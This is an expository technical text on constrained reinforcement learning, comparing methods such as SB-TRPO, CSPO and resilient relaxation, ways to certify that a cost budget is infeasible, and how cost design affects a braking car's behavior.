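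SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. It uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Such an update always exists, so the method needs no separate recovery phase. In practice, it calculates the best step for reward, Δᵣ, and the best step for cost, Δ_c, and combines them:

Δ = (1 − μ)Δᵣ + μΔ_c

It uses the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that achieves the required cost reduction. With β = 1, the underlying rule is the same as CPO's. Kanwar and colleagues used β = 0.75.

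Suppose the delivery robot starts on route C with a budget of 0 and can shift up to 10 percentage points of its trips per update. Shifting all 10 points to A would cut the cost by 0.5, so with β = 0.75 the robot must cut it by at least 0.375. Shifting 9.4 points to B does this and loses less than half as much reward as shifting 10 points to A. The robot therefore moves to B first, arriving after about 11 updates with a cost of 4 and a reward of 6. It can still reduce its cost, so the rule makes it continue to A, which it reaches about a dozen updates later.

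The detour changes the robot's behavior during training but not its final policy. Kanwar and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, no update raises the cost. If the policy stops improving, it is optimal among nearby policies under the plain lexicographic ordering, since none has a lower cost and none with the same cost has a higher reward. SB-TRPO's advantage at an infeasible budget is therefore greatest if training stops early, or if the slower path leads a neural network to a better policy than a direct path would.

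They tested it on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems, with 20 million training steps and five random seeds per method. Every competing method had a budget of 0. The table gives the average reward, the average cost and the share of episodes without a violation for four of the tasks.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% | 0.96 / 0.98 / 99% | 8.7 / 22 / 86% |
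| Car Goal | 2.1 / 18 / 66% | −0.89 / 13 / 82% | 2.6 / 54 / 45% |
| Point Goal | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% | 2.8 / 42 / 47% |
| Point Button | 1.9 / 15 / 47% | −3.2 / 5.8 / 76% | 3.2 / 76 / 18% |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and got far more reward. On the other three tasks, CPO was safer but its reward was negative. On the Goal tasks, a negative reward can mean that the robot moved away from its target. Kanwar and colleagues also found that CPO's updates mostly pointed at right angles to the direction that increases reward, or away from it. They conclude that CPO spent much of its training in recovery.

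SB-TRPO broke the limit in more than half of its Point Button episodes, so anyone who took the budget of 0 literally would choose CPO there. The results also don't show whether zero cost was attainable on these tasks, since no method achieved it on the three harder ones. On two tasks, varying β between 0.6 and 0.9 traded safety for reward at a nearly constant rate. Choosing β is therefore another way to decide how much safety to give up, at least over a limited training run.

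*CSPO* addresses a different weakness, the delay before a multiplier responds to a violation. It keeps the ordinary multiplier but adds a correction whenever the policy is over budget:

effective multiplier = λ + αw × (excess cost)

The weight w is roughly 1/‖b‖², where b is the gradient of the cost, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the excess is g, the shortest step back to the budget has a length of about g/‖b‖. The correction is stronger where the cost changes slowly, because the agent has further to go, and weaker where it changes quickly, to avoid overshooting. With α = 0.3 and an excess of 2, a gradient of length 1 adds 0.6 to the multiplier, while a gradient of length 0.5 adds 2.4.

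The correction disappears as soon as the policy is within budget, so none of it carries over. If the budget is infeasible, the correction never disappears, and it grows stronger as the policy nears its minimum cost and the gradient flattens. The program limits w to keep the calculation stable. The ordinary multiplier also keeps rising. *CSPO* also proposes setting α automatically to the excess divided by the budget, up to a maximum of 1. For the robot on route A with a budget of 1, that ratio is 2, so α would stay at its maximum.

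The experiments cover nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25. On Point Goal, CSPO had a return of 23.8 and a cost of 23.7, while CPO had a return of 22.6 and exceeded the budget with a cost of 26.9. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, CSPO had a return of 1,692 and a cost of 7.1, compared with 607 and 22.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. But on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, CSPO's return of 2,008 was lower than the 2,871 of FOCOPS, which also stayed within budget. At least one method met the budget on every task, so the experiments do not test what CSPO does when no method can. The analysis of CSPO also excludes that case, because it assumes Slater's condition.

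### Putting a price on extra budget

All these methods treat the budget as fixed. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, instead let the training program raise it, at a price that the designer chooses. They borrow the word "resilient" from ecology, where it describes systems that adapt to disruption by changing how they operate. With one budget, the problem becomes

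maximize J(π) − h(u) subject to C(π) ≤ d + u

The relaxation u is at least 0, and h(u) is the penalty for it, in units of reward. The penalty is 0 at u = 0 and rises at a constant or increasing rate as u grows. The relaxed problem has a solution even if the original budget is infeasible, because some policy always meets the relaxed budget when u is large enough.

With a budget of 1, the delivery robot needs a relaxation of 2 to use route A, 3 to use B and 7 to use C. After subtracting a penalty of h(u) = u²/2 for a relaxation of u, A is worth 2 − 2 = 0, B is worth 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, and C is worth 10 − 24.5 = −14.5. The robot chooses B, and mixing routes wouldn't improve on it. With a steeper penalty of h(u) = 2u², the values are −6, −12 and −88, so it chooses A.

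The Lagrangian of the relaxed problem shows what happens to the multiplier:

L = J(π) − h(u) − λ(C(π) − d − u)

A slightly larger u increases the price at the rate h′(u) but reduces the penalty for cost at the rate λ. If h′(u) is below λ, relaxing further is worthwhile. If it is above λ, the agent has relaxed too much. At the optimum the two are equal:

λ = h′(u)

Hounie and colleagues call this balance a resilient equilibrium. The multiplier equals h′(u), the rate at which the penalty for relaxation grows, so it is finite whenever u is. For the robot with h(u) = u²/2, the multiplier is h′(3) = 3, which is within the range of 1 to 4 where B is the best route. With h(u) = 2u², the multiplier is h′(2) = 8, which is high enough to keep the robot on A.

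Training adjusts the policy, the multiplier λ and the relaxation u at the same time. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds d + u, and the relaxation grows while λ exceeds h′(u). With step sizes of 0.1 and h(u) = u²/2, the robot's multiplier climbs to just over 4 after 17 updates, which makes the robot take route A once. The multiplier then settles at 3. If the designer later corrects the budget to 5, the multiplier falls below 1 within six updates and the robot starts to use route C again.

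Different multiples of u² take the robot through all its options at a budget of 1:

| Price h(u) | Relaxation | Route | Cost | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05u² | 7 | C | 8 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.1u² | 5 | B and C equally | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.5u² | 3 | B | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.8u² | 2.5 | A and B equally | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2u² | 2 | A | 3 | 2 | 8 |

A steep enough penalty therefore reproduces the safety-first fallback. The robot stays on A if the marginal penalty at the shortfall, h′(2), is at least 4, which is the reward it could gain per unit of extra cost by moving to B. This holds for h(u) = ku² with any k ≥ 1.

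How steep the penalty must be depends on the alternatives. The fourth route described earlier costs 3.01 and earns 9, so it gives the robot 7 more units of reward than A for 0.01 more units of cost. With a penalty of 2u² for relaxing the budget by u, the robot would take that route, because the extra relaxation adds only 0.08 to the penalty. The penalty would have to be at least 175u² to make the robot choose A. Unlike a lexicographic ordering, a penalty lets the designer accept trades like this one and still reject B.

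The penalty for relaxing the budget also affects budgets that are feasible. With a budget of 5 and no relaxation, the robot earns a reward of 7 and has a multiplier of 1. Under h(u) = u²/2, the first small relaxation adds almost no penalty, so the robot relaxes the budget by 1 and runs at a cost of 6. Even under h(u) = 2u², it exceeds the budget by 0.25. A designer who wants the robot to respect a feasible budget exactly can use a penalty whose slope is already above the multiplier at u = 0, such as h(u) = 2u. The robot then keeps to a budget of 5, and with a budget of 1 it takes route B.

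A linear penalty on relaxing the budget, like this one, has the same effect as a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of excess cost, or a cap of 2 on the multiplier. Hounie and colleagues point out that several familiar methods are special or limiting cases of theirs. Setting the penalty on relaxation to zero removes the constraint, and making it infinite for any relaxation restores the original constraint, provided it is feasible.

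### Guarantees and experiments

Hounie and colleagues developed their method for supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples. They show that an equilibrium exists if the best attainable result improves with diminishing returns as the constraints loosen. The equilibrium is unique if h is strictly convex, as a multiple of u² is. They also bound the error from using a finite dataset and a model with limited flexibility. Part of that bound grows with the slope of h, so a steeper h weakens the guarantee.

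*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) extends the method to agents and proves that diminishing returns always hold for a constrained MDP with stochastic policies. The theory needs a policy that meets the relaxed budget with some margin, which a designer can always arrange by allowing enough relaxation. This requirement replaces Slater's condition for the original budget and bounds the multiplier in the same way, but uses each policy's score instead of its return. The score is the policy's reward minus the relaxation penalty h(u). For the robot with a budget of 1 and h(u) = u²/2, route B with a relaxation of 4 has a margin of 1 and a score of 6 − 8 = −2. The best score is 1.5, so the multiplier can't exceed (1.5 + 2)/1 = 3.5, and its actual value is 3.

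Ding and colleagues give two algorithms. For the simpler one, the average loss of score and the average excess cost over T updates both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. These averages can shrink even while the policy oscillates, so the other algorithm adds a prediction step to each update. Under stronger assumptions about h and the environment, its latest policy and relaxation come within ε of the optimum after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². Both results measure excess cost against the relaxed budget, which may be far above the one the designer set.

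Ding and colleagues tested the algorithms on small problems with deliberately infeasible limits. In one, a robot had to spend as much time as possible in a red area while spending minimum amounts of time in a blue area and a green one. Without relaxation, the learned policy never visited the red area, so the robot gave up its main task for requirements it could not meet. With a penalty of 0.08 times the sum of the squared relaxations, the robot divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward. In a smaller version with three locations, the algorithms relaxed one requirement more than the other, and a higher penalty reduced both relaxations. The method worked as the theory predicts in these experiments, but Ding and colleagues leave to future work the sampled data and approximate value functions that larger problems need.

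Relaxing limits can help most participants but leave some much worse off, as in experiments by Hounie and colleagues. Several clients trained a shared image classifier without pooling their data, and each client's error had to stay close to the average. Clients with many examples of rare classes found this hardest, and the method relaxed their limits the most. On CIFAR-10, between 77% and 79% of clients had higher accuracy than the equally ranked client under fixed limits. The largest gain was about 2 percentage points, but the largest loss was 10. On Fashion-MNIST, more than 90% gained, but the largest loss was 23 points.

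The method is meant to relax the limits that are hardest to meet the most, because relaxing them improves the main objective most. But if each limit protects a different group of people, the people who are hardest to protect will get the least protection. A designer can counter this by setting a larger penalty for relaxing the limits that protect them.

In another experiment, Hounie and colleagues required a classifier of handwritten digits to cope with rotated, shifted and resized images, although each dataset contained only some of these changes. On shifted digits, fixed limits, which required robustness to changes absent from the data, reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 93.7%, while relaxed limits raised it to 95.2%.

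### Who chooses the price

The main objection to relaxation is that the designer now has to choose h, and so must again trade deliveries against collisions, which a separate limit was meant to avoid. It is also easy to choose h badly. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties, which act like a linear h. The robot accumulated very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

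Hounie and colleagues reply that designers already make this compromise, whether they choose penalty weights or constraint levels. A fixed budget implicitly sets how much reward to give up for each unit of cost avoided. The delivery robot's multiplier is 1 at a budget of 5 and 4 at a budget of 3.5, so a designer who picks 3.5 accepts losing as much as 4 units of reward to avoid one unit of cost. The designer usually learns this rate only after training.

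The reply is stronger when the budget is infeasible, because something other than the budget must then determine the fallback. The cap determines it when a multiplier is capped, and the ratio of step sizes determines it when two limits are infeasible and their multipliers are uncapped. In the example with policies P, Q and R, a penalty of 10u₁² + u₂² for relaxing the two limits gives exactly the same mixture as step sizes in a ratio of 10 to 1. The penalty makes explicit a choice that would otherwise be an accidental result of the step sizes, and the designer can discuss it with the people the limits protect.

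A feasible budget still has an advantage over any penalty, because it limits cost whatever the rewards are. Suppose the designer triples every reward, perhaps to make training smoother. With a budget of 5, the robot's best mixture of routes does not change. With a budget of 1 and a penalty of 2u², however, it switches from route A to route B, and its cost rises from 3 to 4. The designer therefore has to revise a penalty whenever the rewards change.

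## How to detect that no policy meets the threshold

A designer who knows that a threshold is feasible can leave it fixed and does not have to set a penalty for relaxing it. Feasibility is much easier to prove than infeasibility, because one policy that meets the threshold is enough to prove it feasible, while proving it infeasible requires ruling out every policy, including those the agent never tried. Most warning signs during training, such as a constraint cost that stays high or a Lagrange multiplier that keeps rising, do not rule out any policy.

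### Minimizing cost alone

The most direct test is to train the agent only to minimize cost and compare the resulting cost with the budget d. In a small problem with known costs and transition probabilities, dynamic programming finds the minimum achievable cost exactly. If the minimum exceeds d, no policy meets the budget, and the difference is the shortfall.

In a larger problem, the agent has to learn the low-cost policy, and the learned policy's cost is only an upper bound on the minimum. If a robot has learned to take route B at a cost of 4, a budget of 5 is feasible. This doesn't establish whether a budget of 3.5 is feasible, though the robot could meet that budget by mixing routes A and B.

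The designer also has to decide which policies to consider. If the robot could stay in its depot, its minimum achievable cost would be 0 and every budget would be feasible, but it would deliver nothing. In that case the designer should minimize cost subject to a minimum number of deliveries.

Random costs add sampling error. Suppose the cost of a trip varies between 0 and 10, and a policy averages 4.5 against a budget of 5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 600 trips are enough for 95% confidence that the expected cost is at most 5. These should be new trips, run after the policy is fixed. If the designer instead picks the best of 20 policies using the same trips that measure their costs, the chosen policy's average will be low partly by luck, and the same guarantee takes about 1,200 trips per policy.

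To prove infeasibility, the designer needs a lower bound that holds for every policy. Sometimes this bound follows from physics. The braking car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop, so no policy can keep it from hitting an obstacle 30 m away.

### A certificate from a linear program

If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the designer knows the probabilities, a linear program can settle the question in both directions. Its variables x(s, a) are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The constrained MDP becomes

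maximize Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d

and, for every state s, Σ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and no x can be negative. The last line requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Every policy produces numbers that satisfy this equation, and any numbers that satisfy it come from some policy.

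The robot makes a single choice, so its variables are the probabilities of the three routes. With a budget of 1, they must satisfy

x_A + x_B + x_C = 1

3x_A + 4x_B + 8x_C ≤ 1

Subtracting three times the first line from the second gives x_B + 5x_C ≤ −2, which is impossible because probabilities can't be negative. The weights −3 and 1 that produce this contradiction are a certificate of infeasibility. Weights of −2 and 1 show only that every policy costs at least 2, but that is over budget, so they are also a certificate. If the budget were 5, no weights would produce a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that every linear program has either a feasible solution or a certificate of infeasibility, but not both.

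For a longer task, a certificate for one budget assigns a number w(s) to each state, such that

w(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) for every state s and action a

If this holds, w(s) is at most the cost of any policy that starts from s. The budget is therefore infeasible if the average of w over the starting states exceeds d. Anyone can check the inequality once for each state and action, without trusting the program that produced w.

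The car's stopping distance works the same way. Let w be 1 when the car is closer to the obstacle than its stopping distance, and 0 otherwise. From any state with w = 1, every action leads either to a collision, which has a cost of 1, or to another state with w = 1.

Certificates can also show that budgets conflict. Suppose the three policies P, Q and R again have costs of (1, 5), (2, 2) and (5, 1), and both budgets are 1.5. P meets the first budget and R meets the second, so minimizing each cost separately would not detect a problem. But the two costs add up to at least 4 under every policy or mixture, and the budgets total only 3. Weighting the two costs equally therefore proves that the agent can't meet both budgets.

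A solver can find a certificate of infeasibility while it tries to solve the original problem. Applegate and colleagues studied the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which alternates between adjusting the solution and adjusting a multiplier for each constraint. They found that when the constraints cannot all be met, the multipliers diverge steadily, and the direction of divergence is a certificate. This holds from any starting point, provided that the product of the two step sizes is less than 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ measures the size of the constraint matrix.

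For the robot with a budget of 1, step sizes of 0.1 are small enough. The solver converges to x_A = 0.4, which is 0.6 short of one trip and 0.2 over budget, so the two multipliers change by −0.06 and +0.02 at each iteration. Their ratio is −3 to 1, the same as in the certificate above.

Applegate and colleagues suggest checking regularly whether the latest change in the multipliers, or their average change per iteration, satisfies the conditions for a certificate. The error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k iterations. The latest change can converge more slowly at first, but it eventually converges much faster on well-behaved problems, so both are worth checking. These checks add almost no computation, whereas solving a separate feasibility problem would roughly double it. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*,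 report that newer variants, which restart periodically, reach the faster rate without assuming that the problem is well-behaved.

These guarantees don't carry over to neural-network policies. The cost of such a policy is generally not a convex function of the network's parameters, so training can get stuck on a high-cost policy when one with a much lower cost exists. The multipliers then reflect the high-cost policy. The transition probabilities are also usually unknown, and a certificate based on estimates proves only that the estimated problem is infeasible.

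A constrained learner also usually keeps one multiplier per limit and nothing that corresponds to w(s), so most of the certificate is missing even if the multiplier diverges at a constant rate. A designer could train another network to represent w, but would then have to verify the inequality for every state and action.

### Multiplier growth as an alarm

A multiplier that keeps growing is still a useful warning, but it grows whenever the agent exceeds its budget, whatever the reason. Of the two robots described earlier, one has a budget of 1 and has settled on route A, and the other has a budget of 5 and has tried only route C. With a step size of 0.1, the first robot's multiplier grows by about 200 in 1,000 updates. The second's grows by about 300, even though its budget is feasible.

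If the agent found the best policy for each value of the multiplier, a rising multiplier could prove infeasibility quite early. With a budget of 1, the first robot's multiplier λ reaches 2.3 after five updates. Route B then has the best score, 6 − 2.3 × 3 = −0.9. A policy within budget would incur no net penalty, so its score would be at least as high as its reward, and no route has a negative reward. Since the best score is below zero, no policy can be within budget.

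The same argument fails for the robot that knows only route C. Its score is 10 − 3λ, which is below zero after 12 updates, but route B would score 6 + λ, which is positive for any λ ≥ 0. The proof requires the best score of all policies, and a slow learner provides only the score of the policy it has found so far.

Slater's condition gives a bound on the optimal multiplier, which can help a designer decide when to suspect that no policy meets the budget. If returns lie between 0 and 10 and some policy is under budget by at least 0.5, the optimal multiplier is at most 10/0.5 = 20. A multiplier that stays above 20 therefore suggests that the margin is smaller than 0.5, that no policy meets the budget, or that the agent is still learning. The designer can then train a separate policy on cost alone, preferably from several random starting points. If any of these runs gets within budget, then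 some policy does meet it.

If the Lagrange multiplier is capped, the sign that no policy meets the threshold has to be how long the multiplier stays at the cap. Reaching a high cap after a long run is better evidence than reaching a low one, but neither proves that the threshold is infeasible.

### Testing one state at a time

A single multiplier can converge even if the budget is infeasible from some starting states. In the earlier example, the two starting states had minimum costs of 3 and 0, and the budget of 2 was feasible on average, so a single multiplier need not diverge.

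Ma and colleagues instead train a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state. Their method, feasible actor-critic, raises the multiplier where the estimated future cost is above d and lowers it where the cost is below d. In the two-state example, λ rises forever in the first state. In the second, it stays finite. If training works as intended, the value of λ(s) shows where the state lies:

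| Multiplier | Position of the state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Inside the feasible region | The best policy stays below the limit anyway |
| Finite and positive | On the edge of the region | The limit prevents the agent from earning more reward |
| Very large | Outside the region | Every policy exceeds the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising |

Ma and colleagues also used the method to train a simulated robot to press buttons while avoiding obstacles. The robot exceeded the limit on dangerous actions in 3 of 100 test episodes, compared with 52 for the safest of the three competing methods, but its return was somewhat lower (17.1 against 18.8). On three simulated walking robots with a speed limit of 1.5, the method stayed below the limit on average and had the highest average return each time.

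The evidence that the multiplier identifies infeasible states is weaker. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with one selected episode from each of two tasks and do not report how often the network mislabels a state. In the button task, the multiplier was very large while a moving block obstructed the robot, which turned around and waited. After the block moved away, the multiplier fell to a finite value as the robot went around fixed obstacles, then to zero on the open path to the goal.

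The estimated cost alone would not have been enough to classify these states. In the car task, it exceeded the limit in a state that Ma and colleagues consider feasible, because the policy there could still improve. The multiplier there stayed finite.

No multiplier in a real program is infinite, so the designer has to choose a cutoff. Ma and colleagues used 2 in both obstacle tasks, based on the average size of the reward gradient divided by that of the cost gradient. For the delivery robot, a cutoff of 2 would classify a feasible budget of 3.5 as infeasible, because the multiplier settles at 4 for that budget. Tripling all the rewards would raise that multiplier to 12 without changing the feasible region.

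A poor policy can cause a false alarm in a single state, just as it can for the whole problem. The proof that λ(s) diverges assumes that every policy exceeds the limit from s, but the update uses only the current policy's cost. Ma and colleagues reduce this risk by training the multiplier network only once costs are close to the limit, though mainly to keep training stable.

### Learning the worst future violation

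Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure with a natural cutoff. They start with a function h(s) that is positive when the agent violates the constraint and zero or negative when it doesn't. The safety value of a state is the largest h that the agent will ever encounter from there:

V(s) = max( h(s), V(s′) )

where s′ is the next state under the policy. (This V is a measure of danger, so lower is safer, unlike the safety values used so far.) The policy is safe from s exactly when V(s) is at most 0.

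For the braking car, let h be the distance in metres by which the car has passed the front of the obstacle, as if it could drive through it. At 20 m/s and 50 m away, a car that brakes fully stops 10 m short, so V = −10. At 30 m, V = 10. The cost of a collision is 1 whether the car needed 1 m more to stop or 30 m more, but V measures how far each state is from the boundary.

V can be positive in a feasible state if the policy is bad. If the car at 50 m coasts for one second before braking, it ends up 10 m past the front of the obstacle, although braking immediately would have avoided the collision. A state is infeasible only if V is positive even under the policy that minimizes V.

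Yu and colleagues maximize reward in states where the constraint is feasible and minimize V in states where it isn't. They don't know in advance which states are feasible, so, like Ma and colleagues, they use a separate multiplier for each state, and they set a large cap on it. In an infeasible state, the multiplier rises toward the cap, and reducing V comes to outweigh earning reward.

They checked the learned boundary against a numerical solution, which Ma and colleagues did not do for their obstacle tasks. In the test problem, a point moved along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, and its position and velocity both had to stay between −5 and 5. At a speed of 2 toward the upper end, the point needs 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 units to stop, so it is safe only up to position 1. The learned safe region closely matched the numerical one.

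In another experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a circular path that extended outside its permitted altitudes. The method learned to follow the path closely within those altitudes without violations. An agent with a more conservative, hand-designed safety function also avoided violations, but only by flying horizontally.

The method assumes that each action has a predictable result. It can handle a cost budget if h measures how far the cost so far exceeds the budget, but then it limits the excess in each run rather than the average across runs. It also breaks the constraint more often early in training, because it explores the edge of the feasible region. RESPO, a later method that the next section covers, extends the approach to random outcomes.

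### Training when feasibility is unknown

A designer may want an agent to be safe in every weather condition without knowing whether that is possible. A common approach trains the agent on the condition where it currently performs worst. But if those conditions include a snowstorm in which every policy crashes, the training program can select that snowstorm repeatedly, and the agent learns nothing about the conditions it could handle.

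Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, look for the largest set of conditions in which a single policy can be safe. When outcomes are predictable, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a crash may only reflect a poor policy. They therefore keep a permanent list of every condition in which the agent has been safe.

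A classifier then learns to predict feasibility from two sources of data. Every condition on the permanent list is labeled feasible, while conditions from the agent's recent runs are labeled feasible only if the agent stayed safe. An impossible condition never produces a safe run, so an ideal classifier never labels it feasible. If the agent forgets how to handle a condition it once solved, the list limits how far the predicted probability of feasibility falls. For example, if 90% of the data comes from the list and the condition is equally common in both sources, the predicted probability is still 0.9 even if the agent now crashes every time.

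The classifier can't distinguish an impossible condition from one that the agent hasn't solved yet. The method developed by So and colleagues therefore keeps training the agent on rejected conditions, along with ordinary ones and previously solved ones in which the agent now does badly. For a one-legged hopping robot, about a third of the samples eventually came from starting positions above a gap between two platforms, and the robot learned to recover from there. Across the tasks tested, the method made over 50% more of the difficult conditions safe than the best existing method.

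Even in the evaluation, the researchers did not know which conditions were feasible. They counted a condition as feasible if at least one of the methods they compared could make it safe, so conditions that none of the methods could make safe did not count against any method.

When outcomes are random, one safe run no longer proves that a policy stays within budget. The delivery robot's shortcut has a cost of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so its expected cost is 1. With a budget of 0.5, a first trip with a cost of 0 would put the shortcut on the permanent list, even though its expected cost is twice the budget.

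### Why safe agents make poor detectors

A feasibility network learns about violations from examples, but a safe agent produces very few. As the agent gets safer, the network's estimates of which states are safe can get worse, and the policy then learns from those estimates. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox.

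Their analysis uses the function

F(s) = E[ γᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is 0 if the policy never violates the constraint, and close to 1 if a violation is imminent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 10 steps away gives 0.90 and one 200 steps away gives 0.13. If the program estimates F by averaging K runs, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^M

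where M and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. With 100 runs, a mean of 50 steps and a standard deviation of 20, the bound is about 9%. If the agent becomes safer and both numbers quadruple, the bound rises to about 490%. The value of F is now much smaller, and the time of the violation varies more. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a safer policy does have a larger σ in states far from a violation.

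These figures are upper limits on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. But the experiments also suggest that the estimates can be inaccurate. Without extra violations, unsafe samples made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all of the 14 tasks. In the four tasks where Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final estimates, the errors varied widely.

One remedy is to train a second policy that tries to violate the constraint while staying similar to the main one. The second policy starts collecting data when more than 95% of recent states appear feasible, and then supplies half of the samples. The program reweights these samples to correct for the difference between the policies. The same amount of data then contains about ten times as many violations in most tasks. In tests, the estimation errors became smaller and centred on zero. The main policy had the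 lowest average cost of all the methods tested, and its return nearly matched the highest.

Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators, where deliberate violations do no damage. On a real site, the designer has far less evidence about the states that matter most. The method also requires a cutoff, which they set at F = 0.1 in every task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a violation still passes if the violation is more than about 229 steps away.

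### How many episodes a narrow margin requires

Even with accurate methods, a budget close to the minimum achievable cost is hard to classify. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how much experience an agent needs to learn a policy that definitely stays within such a budget. Let m be the margin, the budget minus the minimum achievable cost. For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a permitted loss of reward ε, the number of episodes is on the order of

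SAH⁵/(ε²m²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower limit for problems of this kind, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For the delivery robot, the margin changes the requirement as follows:

| Budget | Margin | Episodes, relative to a budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 3.1 | 0.1 | 400 |
| 3.01 | 0.01 | 40,000 |
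| 3 | 0 | No finite bound |

If the agent may exceed the budget by up to ε, it needs only about SAH³/ε² episodes, and the margin no longer matters. An agent that must stay within the budget d needs more because it has to aim for a slightly lower budget, d − Δ, where Δ is a safety buffer. It could reach that target by using the safest policy for a fraction Δ/m of its episodes. An episode earns at most H, so this loses at most HΔ/m in reward. Keeping the loss to at most ε/2 requires a buffer of at most mε/(2H), and the agent has to estimate costs at least that precisely. Replacing ε with mε/(2H) in SAH³/ε² gives the larger formula, apart from a constant factor.

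The result applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes a feasible budget. The zero-violation algorithm even takes m as an input. A designer who knew m would already know the minimum achievable cost, so they would not need a feasibility test.

The algorithm's optimistic cost estimates could still help to prove infeasibility. Liu and colleagues deliberately underestimate the cost of each action by an amount that shrinks as the agent gains experience with that action. The minimum cost under these estimates is therefore, with high probability, no higher than the true minimum. If it exceeds the budget, the budget is almost certainly infeasible.

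### Finding the first ranked limit that fails

With several ranked limits, the designer needs to know how many the agent can meet together, counting from the top. Tercan and Prabhu's approach adds the limits in order and needs only one minimum-cost test per step, which minimizes the next cost subject to the earlier limits.

Take the robot whose limits are a cost of at most 5, then at most 2 units of noise, then at most 20 minutes of travel, and suppose that it must choose a single route. The procedure runs as follows:

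1. Minimize cost. The minimum is 3, so the cost limit is feasible.
2. Minimize noise with the cost limit in place. Route C is too costly, A makes 4 units of noise and B makes 3. The minimum is 3, so the noise limit is infeasible by 1 unit.
3. Stop, and report that the agent can meet only the first limit.

One more test, with the noise limit removed, is useful because it shows that Route A meets the cost and time limits together. The designer then knows that noise is the only obstacle.

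Adding a limit can never make an infeasible problem feasible, so a binary search also works. With seven limits, the designer could first test the top four together, then the top six if those are feasible or the top two if they aren't. This finds the first limit that fails in three tests instead of up to seven. But a false result can waste more effort in a binary search. If slow learning makes the top four limits look infeasible, the search will never test the fifth.

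### A test with three possible answers

Because a failed search for a safe policy proves nothing, a feasibility test should be able to return "undecided". The following procedure keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the minimum achievable cost:

1. Set L to the best available bound that holds for every policy. It can come from physics, from a certificate or from an optimistic model. If there is none, use the lowest cost that the definition allows, which is often 0.
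2. If L is greater than d, return "infeasible" and report a shortfall of at least L − d.
3. Train several policies to minimize cost alone, from different random starting points. Choose the best one and stop changing it.
4. Measure its cost on new episodes, and set U to the measured average plus an allowance for sampling error.
5. If U is at most d, return "feasible" and save the policy as proof.
6. Otherwise, train for longer or improve L, and repeat. When the time or computing budget runs out, return "undecided" together with L and U.

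A designer can use a growing multiplier or a feasibility network to decide when to run this procedure and which starting states to examine, but neither should be enough to return "infeasible". If the bounds depend on samples or an estimated model, the report should also give the probability that they are wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer doesn't know the true costs and obtains L = 2.6 and U = 3.4. A budget of 5 is feasible, a budget of 1 is infeasible by at least 1.6, and a budget of 3.1 is undecided. If the remaining uncertainty comes only from sampling, making the interval ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many trips. That would probably settle a budget of 3.1, but a budget of exactly 3 could stay undecided indefinitely. If the designer can accept a budget of 3.4, no more trips are necessary, because the robot already has a policy that meets it.

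## What the agent does once a violation is certain or the budget is spent

An agent can maximize safety only as the cost signal measures it. At 20 m/s with 30 m to go, the braking car can halve its impact speed, but if every collision has a cost of 1, the agent has no safety reason to brake. If a budget runs out partway through a task, the agent may likewise have no reason to limit further costs.

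### When every crash costs the same

Full braking at 5 m/s² brings the impact speed to √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s, and the car hits the obstacle after 2 seconds. If it coasts, it hits the obstacle at 20 m/s after 1.5 seconds. Suppose the designer rewards speed by subtracting one point for each second of driving:

| Action | Reward | Cost if any collision counts 1 | Cost if it equals the impact speed |
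|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | −2 | 1 | 10 |
| Coast | −1.5 | 1 | 20 |

With a cost of 1 for any collision, braking and coasting tie on cost, so a lexicographic agent chooses by reward and coasts. A constrained agent with multiplier λ compares −2 − λ for braking with −1.5 − λ for coasting. Coasting is always ahead by 0.5, so the car never brakes, however large λ grows.

If the cost equals the impact speed, the lexicographic agent brakes. The constrained agent brakes once λ exceeds 0.5/10 = 0.05. With a budget of 0 and a step size of 0.1, its first update after a crash at 20 m/s raises λ by 2, which is more than enough to make it brake.

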